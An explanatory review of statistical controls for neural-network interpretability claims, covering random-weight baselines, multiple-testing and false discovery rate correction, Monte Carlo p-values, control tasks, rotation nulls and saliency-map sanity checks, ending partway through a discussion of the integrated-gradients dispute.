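# Statistical controls for interpretability claims: random-network nulls, false discovery rate control and uncertainty estimates

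## Interpretability claims and the statistics needed to test them

Interpretability research studies how neural networks work internally. Its best-known branch is mechanistic interpretability, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. A typical claim is that one part of a language model copies a name from earlier in the sentence, or that a certain layer encodes whether a film review is favourable. Researchers usually arrive at such claims by measuring hundreds or thousands of parts and keeping those that stand out. Some parts will stand out by chance, and some measurements would look just as good in a network that had learned nothing. The main statistical controls for these problems are comparison with networks whose weights are random, correction for the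 number of parts searched, and uncertainty estimates for the effects measured.

Brain imaging faced the problem of chance findings earlier, and its standard cautionary example is a scan of a dead salmon. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put the salmon in an fMRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. An fMRI analysis divides the brain into small cubes called voxels and tests each one separately for a change in signal while a photograph is displayed. Of the 8,064 voxels searched, 16 passed a threshold of p < 0.001, several of them in a cluster inside the brain cavity. At that threshold, noise alone would produce a false positive in a given voxel less than one time in a thousand, so about eight would be expected across the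 whole search. The actual count can exceed eight because the team had smoothed the images, as is usual, so neighbouring voxels shared noise and false positives came in clumps. When the team corrected for the number of voxels tested, no voxels passed, even at a very lenient threshold of 0.25.

Many other fMRI studies had used the same uncorrected analysis. In the journal version of the study (2010), Bennett, Baird and colleagues found that 193 of 260 fMRI papers published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 had corrected for multiple tests, as had 42 of 68 in the *Journal of Cognitive Neuroscience*. At one conference poster session, 9 of 42 had. Many of the others relied on a stricter cut-off and a minimum cluster size, but the article cites simulations in which p < 0.005 and a ten-voxel minimum still produced "significant" clusters in pure noise almost every time.

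### The same experiment on a network

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations that multiply and combine its inputs using numbers called weights. Initialisation sets the weights to random starting values, and training then adjusts them. When the network processes a text, each layer computes a new list of numbers, called activations, from the previous layer's list. The activations change with every input, but the weights are fixed after training. A component is any part of the network that a claim is about, such as a neuron (a single activation value), an attention head (a unit that moves information between words), a whole layer, or a connection between two parts.

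A randomly initialised network is a good control for interpretability methods because it has the architecture of a language model but has learned nothing. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) gave random weights to BERT, Google's 2018 language model, and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. They extracted the principal components of each layer's activations, which are the directions along which the activations vary most. Some of these components correlated with the sentiment of the review at p < 0.05. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, also distinguished favourable sentences from unfavourable ones better than chance. Taken at face value, these results would mean that an untrained network represents sentiment in identifiable places.

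Two separate errors produce this result, and the cure for one does nothing for the other.

Like the salmon result, the correlations come from running many tests without correcting for their number. With 300 sentences, a correlation of about 0.11 reaches p < 0.05 but accounts for little more than 1% of the variation. If a researcher checked, say, 50 principal components in each of BERT's 12 layers, about 30 of the 600 correlations would pass by chance. Méloux and colleagues note that none of the correlations they found would remain significant after correcting for the number of pairs.

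The probe's success is not due to chance, and no such correction would remove it. Even with random weights, BERT turns each word into its own list of numbers, and the random layers scramble those lists without erasing them. A sentence containing "dreadful" therefore gives different activations from one containing "delightful", and a classifier can learn the difference. The activations do contain information about sentiment, but it comes from the reviewer's words, so beating a coin toss doesn't show that the network has learned to represent sentiment. Testing that claim requires the accuracy of the same probe on untrained copies of the network, a comparison that Méloux and colleagues turn into a formal test. Collecting more sentences would only make the wrong conclusion look better supported, because it would strengthen the evidence that the probe beats a coin toss.

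### What the methods measure

A probe is a classifier or regression trained to predict a property from a network's activations, and its accuracy on held-out examples is the evidence it provides. Even in a trained network, high accuracy does not show that the network uses the information. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which models encoded linguistic properties that their task did not require.

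Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for structure in a network's activations without specifying that structure in advance. An SAE is a small second network trained to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry, called a latent, has its own direction and an activation value for every input. Researchers usually name a latent by reading the texts on which that value is highest. Hu and colleagues point out that the decomposition is not unique.

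Activation patching goes further than observation because the researcher changes an activation and checks how the output responds. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), the researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing one component's activation with the saved value. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that component carries information about the landmark. Patching a component that only encodes that the sentence is in English would have no effect, since both prompts are in English.

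Ablation removes a component's contribution, commonly in one of three ways. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over a set of inputs, and resample ablation sets it to its value on another input drawn at random. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, warn that each replacement deletes the information the component carried about the input and may also pass false information to later layers, an effect they call spoofing.

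Patching every component in turn takes at least one run of the network per component, which is slow in a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together from gradients, the rates at which the output changes as each activation changes. According to Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, this takes two forward passes through the network and one backward pass. The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly with the activations, so it can be very inaccurate where the relationship is nonlinear.

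A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. The usual test case is a prompt that describes Mary and John going to a store and ends with "Mary gave the apple to". GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, correctly supplies "John". To measure a circuit's faithfulness, researchers ablate or patch everything outside it and check how closely the output matches that of the full network.

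### One head, a hundred prompts

An example with invented numbers illustrates the statistical terms. Suppose a researcher wants to test whether one attention head in GPT-2 small helps with prompts like the one about Mary and John. She writes 100 such prompts and measures the model's preference for the right name as that name's raw score minus the wrong name's. She does this once with the head intact and once with it mean-ablated. The drop in preference averages 0.30, with a standard deviation of 1.2 across prompts.

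Before calculating anything, she has to define her estimand, the exact quantity the experiment aims to measure. Here it is the average drop over all prompts of this type under mean ablation. Reporting "the effect of the head" without naming the ablation would leave the size of the effect uncertain by a factor of several. Li and Janson ablated heads and other blocks in GPT-2 small on this same task, and used as their reference the constant replacement value that does the least harm. For the median component, the loss in performance under that reference was 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation, 17.7% of the loss under resample ablation and 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation.

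The standard error of the researcher's average over 100 prompts is the typical amount by which that average would move if she drew a fresh set of 100. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of prompts, which here is 1.2 / √100 = 0.12. Readers often cannot tell whether an error bar shows the standard deviation or the standard error, and in this case the two differ tenfold. The reporting checklist in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) requires authors to state which one they plot and what source of variation it captures.

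A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the average, here from 0.06 to 0.54. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, explain that if researchers computed such intervals repeatedly in valid applications, 95% of them would, on average, contain the true value. The 95% is therefore not the probability that this particular interval contains the true value.

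To test the head, she starts with the null hypothesis that the true average drop is zero, which is the assumption she will try to discredit. She then summarizes the data in one number, the test statistic. Here it is the average drop divided by its standard error, 0.30 / 0.12 = 2.5. The p-value is the probability of a test statistic at least that far from zero if the null hypothesis is true. It is about 0.014, below the customary cut-off of 0.05.

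People often misread p-values. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, found errors even among people with advanced statistical training. A common one is to take the p-value for the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Greenland and colleagues point out that the calculation also depends on all the assumptions behind it, including that nobody picked the result for presentation because its p-value was small. If our researcher tried every head and wrote up the best one, 0.014 understates how often chance alone would produce a result at least that strong.

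A test can produce a false positive, where a head passes although its true effect is zero, or it can miss a real effect. With a cut-off of 0.05, 5% of heads with no effect will pass. Power is the probability that the test detects a real effect. If the true drop is 0.30, an experiment with 100 prompts will detect it about 70% of the time, and one with 25 prompts less than a quarter of the time. A head that fails the 25-prompt test may therefore matter just as much as one that passes with 100 prompts.

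Rejecting the null hypothesis that the true effect is exactly zero may not mean much. With enough prompts, even a minute drop becomes statistically significant, and removing a head from a randomly initialised network will generally change its output too. As with the sentiment probe, the arithmetic is sound, but the null hypothesis is too easy to reject for the claim the researcher wants to make.

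### Testing every head

Researchers rarely test only one component. Heimersheim and Nanda describe exploratory patching as typically a sweep across layers, positions and components, one at a time. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. If none of them affected the task and a researcher tested them all at 0.05, about seven would pass by chance. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive among all the tests, and in this sweep it would exceed 99.9% if the tests were independent. The Bonferroni rule keeps that rate at or below a chosen level by dividing the level by the number of tests. Each head would then need a p-value of at most 0.05 / 144, or about 0.00035, so the head with p = 0.014 would not pass.

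Bennett and colleagues observe that guarding against even a single false positive loses the most statistical power. A more lenient option is to control the false discovery rate (FDR), which is the expected share of false positives among the components reported as discoveries. Suppose that ten of the 144 heads matter and the experiment detects all ten. At an uncorrected threshold of 0.05, the other 134 produce between six and seven false positives on average, so about 40% of the reported heads are wrong, even though every one has a p-value below 0.05. Holding the FDR at 5% would reduce the expected share to at most one in twenty. That is often good enough for a shortlist of heads that someone will examine one by one, but there is more reason to use the stricter standard when a paper names a single head as the source of a behaviour.

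Statisticians have several procedures for holding either rate at a chosen level, and Bennett and colleagues noted in 2010 that every major fMRI package included some form of correction. Interpretability has been slower to settle on a practice. In May 2026, the review *High-Dimensional Statistics* listed multiple-testing frameworks for validating circuits, when a search screens thousands of neurons, as something statisticians could still develop.

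## Comparing a trained network with randomly initialised copies

Chance is the wrong baseline for a probe because random layers still pass on information about the input, as the untrained BERT in the film-review example showed. Hewitt and Liang point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) that a sufficiently flexible probe with enough training data can learn any task from activations that preserve the whole input.

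A randomly initialised network can score well above chance, which makes chance too low a baseline. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched the individual activation values of three language models for features that respond to particular kinds of word. It scored the features by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.50. Qwen 3.5-4B scored 0.608 with random weights and 0.801 when trained, Gemma 3-4B scored 0.603 and 0.763, and Mistral 7B scored 0.679 and 0.844. Training therefore added between 0.16 and 0.19, whereas a comparison with chance would have suggested 0.26 to 0.34. The paper attributes the random networks' above-chance scores to embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words at a network's input. Words with similar embeddings still have similar activations after passing through random layers.

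Sometimes an untrained network reproduces the whole finding. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2025) probed SynFlowNet, a network that learns to assemble molecules from purchasable ingredients. Linear probes could predict eleven chemical properties from its activations, but an untrained network with the same architecture gave essentially the same results for every property. The two scores for drug-likeness were within 0.005 of each other, even though SynFlowNet's training had rewarded that property. The information came from the atom descriptions in the input and the way the architecture combines them.

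*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) suggests that random layers may amplify the sparse structure of language as well as pass it along. Language is sparse in the sense that any particular concept appears in only a few texts. Such amplification would help explain why sparse autoencoders also find apparently interpretable latents in random networks.

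### The Monte Carlo test

One untrained copy gives a baseline but does not show how much the score varies from one set of random weights to the next. Méloux and colleagues therefore propose a Monte Carlo test, which simulates the null hypothesis many times:

1. Choose a test statistic T in advance, such as a probe's accuracy on held-out sentences.
2. Run the analysis on the trained network and record the result, T_obs.
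3. Make B copies of the network with the same architecture and fresh random weights.
4. Rerun the whole analysis on each copy and record its T.
5. Count the copies whose T is at least as high as T_obs. Call this number b and compute

p = (1 + b) / (B + 1)

Suppose a probe reaches 84% accuracy on the trained network. If one of 20 random copies does at least as well, p = 2/21, or about 0.095. If none does, p = 1/21, or about 0.048, which is the smallest p-value 20 copies can give. With 100 copies the smallest is 1/101, or about 0.0099. A researcher using the customary cut-off of 0.05 needs at least 19 copies.

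The fourth step is easy to get wrong. Suppose a researcher picks the best of 12 layers in the trained network but examines only one layer in each of 20 copies. Even if training had made no difference, the trained network would often outscore every copy because its score is the highest of 12. If the layers' scores were independent, this would happen 12 times in 32, or 37.5% of the time, instead of the 4.8% expected if she also picked the best layer in each copy. She must also train a new probe on each copy. A probe fitted to the trained network would fail on a random one because the useful directions are different, which would make the baseline too low.

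The extra 1 in the formula counts the trained network itself. Without it, a researcher with 20 copies and a nominal cut-off of 5% would reject the null hypothesis whenever b was 0 or 1, giving a false positive rate of 2/21, or 9.5%. She would also sometimes get a p-value of zero, which no finite set of copies can justify. In *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, Phipson and Smyth (2010) show that if researchers test 30,000 genes using 1,000 random permutations each, about 30 genes will get a p-value of exactly zero even when no gene has any effect. No correction for multiple tests can remove them, because zero is below every threshold.

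The guarantee depends on exchangeability. According to *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Significance Tests* (2023), the real case and its simulated copies are exchangeable if their joint distribution under the null hypothesis stays the same when they are reordered in any way. Each of the 101 scores is then equally likely to be the highest under the null hypothesis, so the trained network has a 1/101 chance of ranking first.

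The researcher already knows that the trained network's weights are not random, so she is testing the narrower hypothesis that training made no difference to this particular statistic. If she rejects it, she has evidence that random weights of this kind would rarely produce so high a score, but she does not yet know which effect of training was responsible. For instance, training changes both the overall size of the weights and their arrangement, and either could affect a probe.

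Exchangeability is harder to secure when researchers make the copies by altering the trained network instead of drawing new weights. Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Monte Carlo testing*, study simulated copies made by taking random steps away from the observed data. Under the null hypothesis, each copy may be exchangeable with the original as a pair, even though the full collection is not exchangeable. They prove that the false-positive rate at a cut-off of α is still at most 2α if the original and each copy behave like independent draws from a common hidden source. Where that condition fails, the rate can be much higher. A network null that met this weaker condition could still be useful, but a cut-off of 0.05 would guarantee only that the false-positive rate is at most 10%.

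### Three probing experiments

Méloux and colleagues applied the test to three probing tasks, each with 100 random copies. In the first, they averaged BERT's activations over the words of each film-review sentence and trained a linear probe to predict sentiment. They used 1,000 sentences and ten-fold cross-validation, training on nine tenths of the data, testing on the remaining tenth and repeating until every sentence had been tested. Probes on every layer of the trained network predicted sentiment much better than guessing. The gap between the trained network and the random copies grew in the later layers but was not statistically significant at any layer.

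This does not show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment, since sentiment can often be predicted from single words. A trained network should have a clearer advantage on sentences whose individual words are misleading, such as "I expected a dreadful film and was wrong".

The second task was to predict each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. The team trained one probe per layer on 500 sentences from CoNLL-2003, a standard collection of annotated news text. Accuracy peaked in BERT's middle layers, as earlier researchers had found. The effects were large compared with always guessing the most common label, but much smaller compared with the random copies, and only the middle layers still did significantly better than those copies. Méloux and colleagues stress that the other layers do contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already in the word embeddings and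 remains after a pass through random layers. They suggest a contrasting task whose answer a linear probe cannot read from the words themselves.

For the third task, they returned to earlier work on whether language models have an internal map of the world. They trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, on the places' names. The test statistic was R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that a probe explains. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than always predicting the average location.

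This time the random copies kept the trained embeddings, and only the transformer blocks, the repeated units that process those embeddings, received random weights. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Random blocks lowered it to about 0.38 by the last layer, while the trained blocks raised it slightly. By the final layers, the trained network had a clearly higher R² than the random copies.

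The result supports the modest claim that the blocks add to geographical structure already present in the input embeddings. That structure may still come from training, because the embeddings are trained too. To test the effect of the whole training process, researchers would have to randomise the embeddings as well.

### What a Z score of 25 means

Méloux and colleagues also report how far the trained network lies from its random copies as a Z score:

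Z = (T_obs − mean of the null scores) / standard deviation of the null scores

For the final layers in the place-name experiment, Z was about 25. If the null scores were exactly normally distributed, that would correspond to a p-value below 10⁻¹³⁰, but the smallest possible Monte Carlo p-value from 100 copies is 0.0099.

A p-value as small as 10⁻¹³⁰ would depend entirely on the assumed shape of the distribution. A hundred randomly initialised copies show roughly where most random networks score, but they give almost no information about scores that occur even once in a million networks. *Multivariate Chebyshev Inequality with Estimated Mean and Variance* (2015) describes an older result, by Saw and colleagues, that does not assume a normal distribution. Given the mean and standard deviation of N draws, it limits the probability that the next draw will lie at least a given number of standard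 deviations from that mean. For 100 draws, the limit is about 0.05 at five standard deviations. It falls to 1/101 just beyond ten and then stops falling. Without further assumptions, a Z score of 25 therefore justifies no smaller a p-value than a Z score of 11.

The Z score is still useful as an effect size, since it shows how large the difference is compared with the variation among random networks. But it can be large simply because that variation is small, so readers need the raw difference as well. If the R² of the random copies had a standard deviation of 0.002, a Z score of 25 would mean a gain of 0.05. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the same Z score would mean a gain of 0.25.

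When researchers test every layer or neuron separately, corrections for multiple tests often require p-values much smaller than 0.0099.

### What to randomise

Full randomisation is one of several ways to build a null. The choice depends on the claim, because a null can only test whether a result relies on structure that the null destroys.

| Null | What it keeps | What it destroys | What it can test |
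|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | Architecture and usual starting scale | Everything learned, including the scale of the trained weights | Whether training changed the result |
| Re-randomised weights with matched norms | Architecture and the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix | The learned arrangement of the weights | Whether the result depends on more than the size of the weights |
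| Random blocks with trained embeddings | What the network learned about individual words | Learned processing in the blocks | Whether the blocks add to the embeddings |
| One re-initialised block | The rest of the trained network | What that block learned | Whether that block contributes to the result |
| Rotated activations | Distances and angles between activations | Their alignment with individual neurons | Whether single neurons are special |
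| Shuffled labels | Activations and label frequencies | The link between them | Whether the probe beats chance |
| Control task | Activations and a consistent label for each word | The linguistic meaning of the labels | How well the probe could do by memorising words |
| Partly trained checkpoint | Learning up to that point | Later learning | When the result appeared in training |

The obvious starting point is to use the network's initial weights, which are public for some models, including Pythia. But a trained network's weights can differ greatly in size from its initial ones, and this affects how activations grow from layer to layer. Heap and colleagues therefore also drew new weights from a normal distribution with the mean and variance of each trained matrix. On several measures, autoencoders trained on these networks resembled those from the trained model more closely than autoencoders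 trained on the initial weights did. A researcher who used only the initial weights might attribute a difference to learning when it came from the scale of the weights.

There can also be more than one reasonable way to initialise the untrained networks. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) tested whether Claude, Anthropic's language model, could tell from a small network's weights what task the network had learned. The tests included untrained networks initialised with the software's default settings and, in one experiment, others initialised with the scheme that the training procedure used. The prompt had the same wording for every network and always allowed "untrained" as an answer. If Claude confidently named a task for an untrained network, it could only be drawing on its prior expectations.

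A difference between a trained network and its randomly initialised copies may reflect some general change in behaviour rather than the mechanism in the claim. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) describes networks that learned to imitate the choices of a teacher network. As a control, the researchers replaced the teacher with randomly initialised networks. These differed from the teacher both in their choices and in how strongly they responded to interventions, so the researchers conclude that the control does not isolate the effect of architecture. The same caution applies to random copies of a language model, which do not produce sensible text.

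Re-initialising a single block is more targeted, but what a drop shows depends on where the researcher reads the activations. Immediately after the block, a drop shows that what the block had learned was contributing to the result. Several layers later, the drop may instead come from disruption, because the trained layers in between have received activations unlike any in their training. An ablation can similarly pass false information to later layers.

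Partly trained checkpoints are better suited to showing when in training a result appears than to producing a p-value. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, examined snapshots of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network. Units that respond to objects and their parts began to appear at about 10,000 training steps, while the baseline model was trained for 300,000. One unit already detected snowy mountains at step 2,446. Successive snapshots of one run resemble each other, so they are not exchangeable draws, and counting how many score above the final network would not give a valid p-value.

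### Shuffled labels and control tasks

Shuffling the labels breaks the connection between a network's activations and the property of interest without changing the network. The researcher then trains a new probe on the shuffled labels. *Refit the Probe* (2026) applied this control to networks that had learned formal tasks such as parity (whether a count is odd or even), using ten shuffles and three trained networks per task. For parity, the control probes' average accuracy stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%, while probes trained on the real labels reached 99.97% or more.

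They moved each sequence's labels as a unit, which preserves patterns within a sequence that a probe might otherwise exploit. The Monte Carlo formula also applies to shuffled labels. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) sets out conditions under which it is exact, including that the shuffles differ from each other and from the original order. Phipson and Smyth show that duplicate shuffles make the formula slightly conservative.

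A result that passes the shuffled-label test can still fail a comparison with random networks. For instance, the probe on untrained BERT would beat shuffled labels. Researchers can use shuffled labels to rule out chance and leaks in the analysis, but not to show that training created the information.

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks for a different problem, which is that a probe may do well by memorising words. They probed ELMo, a 2018 language model, for parts of speech, using 45 labels. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random label and kept it for every occurrence. "Dog" might always have label 17 and "ran" label 4. These random labels had no linguistic meaning, so a probe could succeed only by recognising each word and remembering its label.

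They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task:

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the larger neural network were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network could memorise far more. Reducing it from 1,000 hidden units to 10 made it much more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, a popular way to limit a probe by randomly switching off parts of it during training, did not reliably make probes more selective.

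Control tasks can also change which layer appears to represent a property best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probes may have been more accurate on the first layer because individual words are easier to identify there.

Testing on new sentences does not solve this problem, since most of the words in them also occur in the training data, but it does catch cruder memorisation. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), 591 of 1,272 probes fitted their training data well. On held-out data, 165 of those 591 still worked and 426 almost completely failed.

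*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are too unlike language to be a fair comparison. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it has one label regardless of context. Because the labels are independent of each other, the best strategy is to memorise them and guess the most common label for any unfamiliar word. The paper instead proposes a control function, which keeps the real labels and replaces the activations with a poorer representation, such as one fixed vector per word. Belinkov's survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) presents both approaches as responses to the worry that a probe's performance may reveal more about the probe than about the network.

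Another response is to measure how difficult the probe's task is. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) summarises results from Voita and Titov, who calculated how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. The message is longer when the probe needs many examples or a complicated rule. At one layer, accuracy was similar on the real task (97.5%) and the control task (91.9%), but the control task's message was about 5.5 times as long (470 kilobits, compared with 85).

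Researchers can also leave out the network and give a classifier only the input. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained one on short strings of characters from the text to see how much of a probe's success surface wording could explain. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model saw test questions during training, requires a comparison with the strongest classifier that researchers can build from surface differences between the two sets of questions. These baselines take little compute and are often hard to beat. They do not replace random networks, because a classifier that works directly on text may be better or worse than a random transformer at exposing the same information.

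### Why rotation cannot test an ordinary probe

A rotation turns the whole set of activations around the origin. Every activation keeps its length, and the distances and angles between activations stay the same, but each new axis is a mixture of the original neurons.

A linear probe calculates a weighted sum w·h, where h is the activation vector and w contains the probe's weights. Suppose a researcher rotates every activation with a matrix Q, giving Qh. A new probe with weights Qw then makes exactly the same predictions:

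(Qw)·(Qh) = w·h

The new weights also have the same total size as the old ones, so a standard penalty on large weights makes no difference. In principle, the probe's accuracy is identical after every rotation. Every null then ties with the trained network, so b equals B and the Monte Carlo p-value is (1 + B)/(B + 1) = 1. This would happen even if the network had learned a perfect representation of the property, because the rotations don't change what the probe measures.

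Rotation is informative when the claim concerns individual neurons. For example, suppose one neuron has value 1 when a picture contains a dog and 0 otherwise, another does the same for outdoor scenes, and all four combinations are equally common. The first neuron detects dogs with 100% accuracy. After a 45-degree rotation, one new axis is proportional to the sum of the two neurons and the other to their difference. A dog indoors and an empty field now have the same value on the first axis. Neither axis alone can detect dogs with more than 75% accuracy, although a linear probe that uses both still reaches 100%.

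Zhou and colleagues carried out this test on 256 units in AlexNet. They compared the image regions where each unit was most active with regions labelled for 1,197 visual concepts, including colours, materials and objects. They counted a unit as a detector for a concept if the regions overlapped enough. Randomly rotating the activations reduced the number of distinct concepts with a detector by 80%. The network could still use the rotated activations. When the team retrained the later layers, accuracy was 51.7% with rotation and 51.9% without it. The concepts were therefore more closely aligned with individual units than with random directions in the same space.

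They repeated the rotation ten times on each of two versions of AlexNet. With ten null samples, the p-value cannot be lower than 1/11, or about 0.09, so the size of the drop is better evidence here than any significance test.

The rotation null also has a limit, because there is little reason to expect a network's original axes to be more interpretable than rotated ones unless something in the architecture singles them out. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) rotated the activations of several image networks. Rotation made individual neurons less interpretable in an ordinary ResNet-50, but not in a modified version without an activation function at the rotated layer. An activation function operates on each neuron separately, which makes individual neurons more likely to become meaningful units.

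An analysis of recorded activations does not require feeding the rotated activations back into the network. If later layers do receive them, the researcher has to undo the rotation first, or those layers will process the wrong input. Retraining may not correct the problem. In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023), retraining could not reverse a random rotation in small image classifiers, and the loss of accuracy was similar to leaving the affected layers untrained.

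A control can also be too easy because a method passes it automatically. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, the researchers reordered the hidden units of a trained network without changing the function it computed. Claude's description of the network stayed the same, as it should have, but the researchers concluded that the control was close to trivial for Claude.

### One trained network or many

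A Monte Carlo test with one trained network and 100 random copies supports a claim about that trained network, but does not show that another training run would produce the same result. A new run starts from different weights and usually goes through the data in a different order, both of which depend on a number called the random seed. For a claim that training on English text produces a certain structure, the relevant sample size is the number of trained networks.

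In *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, Parra (2026) trained 25 versions of GPT-2 small using several seeds, five on simple English stories and five on each of four kinds of computer code. He then measured how well their activations predicted the brain responses of people reading or listening to English, using the correlation between predicted and actual responses. He used three untrained networks as a reference.

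On one set of brain scans, the average correlation was 0.122 for the English models, 0.069 for the code models and 0.064 for the untrained networks. The code models were only about 0.004 above the untrained networks, though a comparison with zero would make them appear to have learned something relevant to how people process language. On a second set, the figures were 0.325 for the English models, 0.266 for the code models and 0.274 for the untrained networks. Parra therefore treats the untrained networks as a matched reference for what training adds, not as a chance level.

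All five English models beat all three untrained networks on both sets. There are 56 ways to choose which three of the eight networks are untrained, so a complete separation in a direction fixed beforehand has a probability of 1/56 under the null hypothesis. Allowing for either direction doubles this to 0.036, the figure Parra reports. A separate test of the average difference was not significant after correction for the study's twelve comparisons (adjusted p = 0.145). Three untrained networks are too few to show reliably how much such networks vary. The difference between the English and code models, based on 25 trained networks, remained significant after correction. On two further sets of brain data, Parra found no significant difference between English and code.

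The smallest one-sided p-value such a comparison can give is 1 divided by the number of ways to choose s networks from s + r, where s is the number of trained networks and r is the number of random ones. With one trained network and 100 random copies, this minimum is 1/101, as in the Monte Carlo test. With five of each, it is 1/252, or about 0.004. Ten networks can thus give a smaller p-value than 101, and the result also applies to the training procedure. However, researchers have to train five networks, which is feasible for GPT-2 small but too expensive for the largest models.

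Some findings hold up well across seeds. Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet from three further random starts and found similar numbers of concept detectors each time. Similar counts do not mean that the individual neurons matched. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* reports how closely the neurons of one network correlate with those of another after the best possible pairing. For all but the narrowest networks, two untrained, randomly initialised networks matched each other better than two trained ones did. A researcher who looked only at trained networks could have taken their correlation as a sign that training leads to the same neurons, even though training had made the networks less alike.

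## Saliency maps and sparse autoencoders tested against random baselines

Researchers compared trained networks with random ones before language models became the main subject of interpretability. The best-known early test concerned saliency maps, which highlight the pixels supposedly responsible for an image classifier's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a classifier's learned weights with random ones and checked whether the maps changed. If a method produces the same maps whatever the weights are, those maps cannot explain what the classifier has learned.

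### Randomising an image classifier layer by layer

The team's largest experiment used Inception v3, a network that recognises objects in photographs. They randomised its weights in 17 stages, starting at the output and working back towards the pixels, and recomputed the maps after each stage. They called this cascading randomisation. In another version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others as they were. They also tested smaller networks that classified handwritten digits and pictures of clothes.

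Most of the methods tested are variations on the gradient, which measures how much the score for a class would change if a pixel changed slightly.

| Method | How it makes the map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Shows the gradient for each pixel | Passed |
| GradCAM | Weights the last convolutional layer's activations by their gradients | Passed |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value | Depends on whether the comparison keeps plus and minus signs |
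| Integrated gradients | Adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one, then multiplies by the difference between the two images | Depends on whether the comparison keeps plus and minus signs |
| Guided Backprop | Calculates the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network | Failed |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies the GradCAM map by the Guided Backprop map | Failed |

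The Guided Backprop maps hardly changed even when the network had no trained weights left. Adebayo and colleagues found that the maps looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. To explain the similarity, they analysed a network with a single 3×3 filter, where the gradient at a pixel depends on which neighbouring units are switched on. That pattern is the same throughout a patch of clear sky but changes at the outline of a bird, so the outline appears in the map even when the filter is random. Viewers may find such a map convincing because they expect a good explanation to pick out the bird.

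The team also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. This control changes the network itself, unlike the shuffled-label test for probes. The networks memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images. For a network trained this way, Guided Backprop still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant.

Researchers running a probing experiment hope that the trained network will score higher than its random copies, whereas in a saliency test they hope that the trained and random networks will produce different maps. The result of a saliency test depends on how they measure that difference and how large a difference they should expect. Adebayo and colleagues did not calculate a p-value, and later critics disputed both their measure and the size of the difference they expected.

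### The dispute over the saliency tests

The earliest dispute was over integrated gradients. A workshop paper by several members of Adebayo's team found that the method's maps of handwritten digits barely changed under randomisation. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied in *A Note About*, defending the method they had helped to introduce a year earlier.

Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical digit image are black, and integrated gradients gives them an importance of exactly zero when the reference image is all black. Any two maps of the same digit therefore agreed on most of the image. The workshop paper had also discarded the signs of the other pixels' scores. If 80% of pixels are zero in both maps and the rest are positive but unrelated, the rank correlation between the maps is about 0.98.

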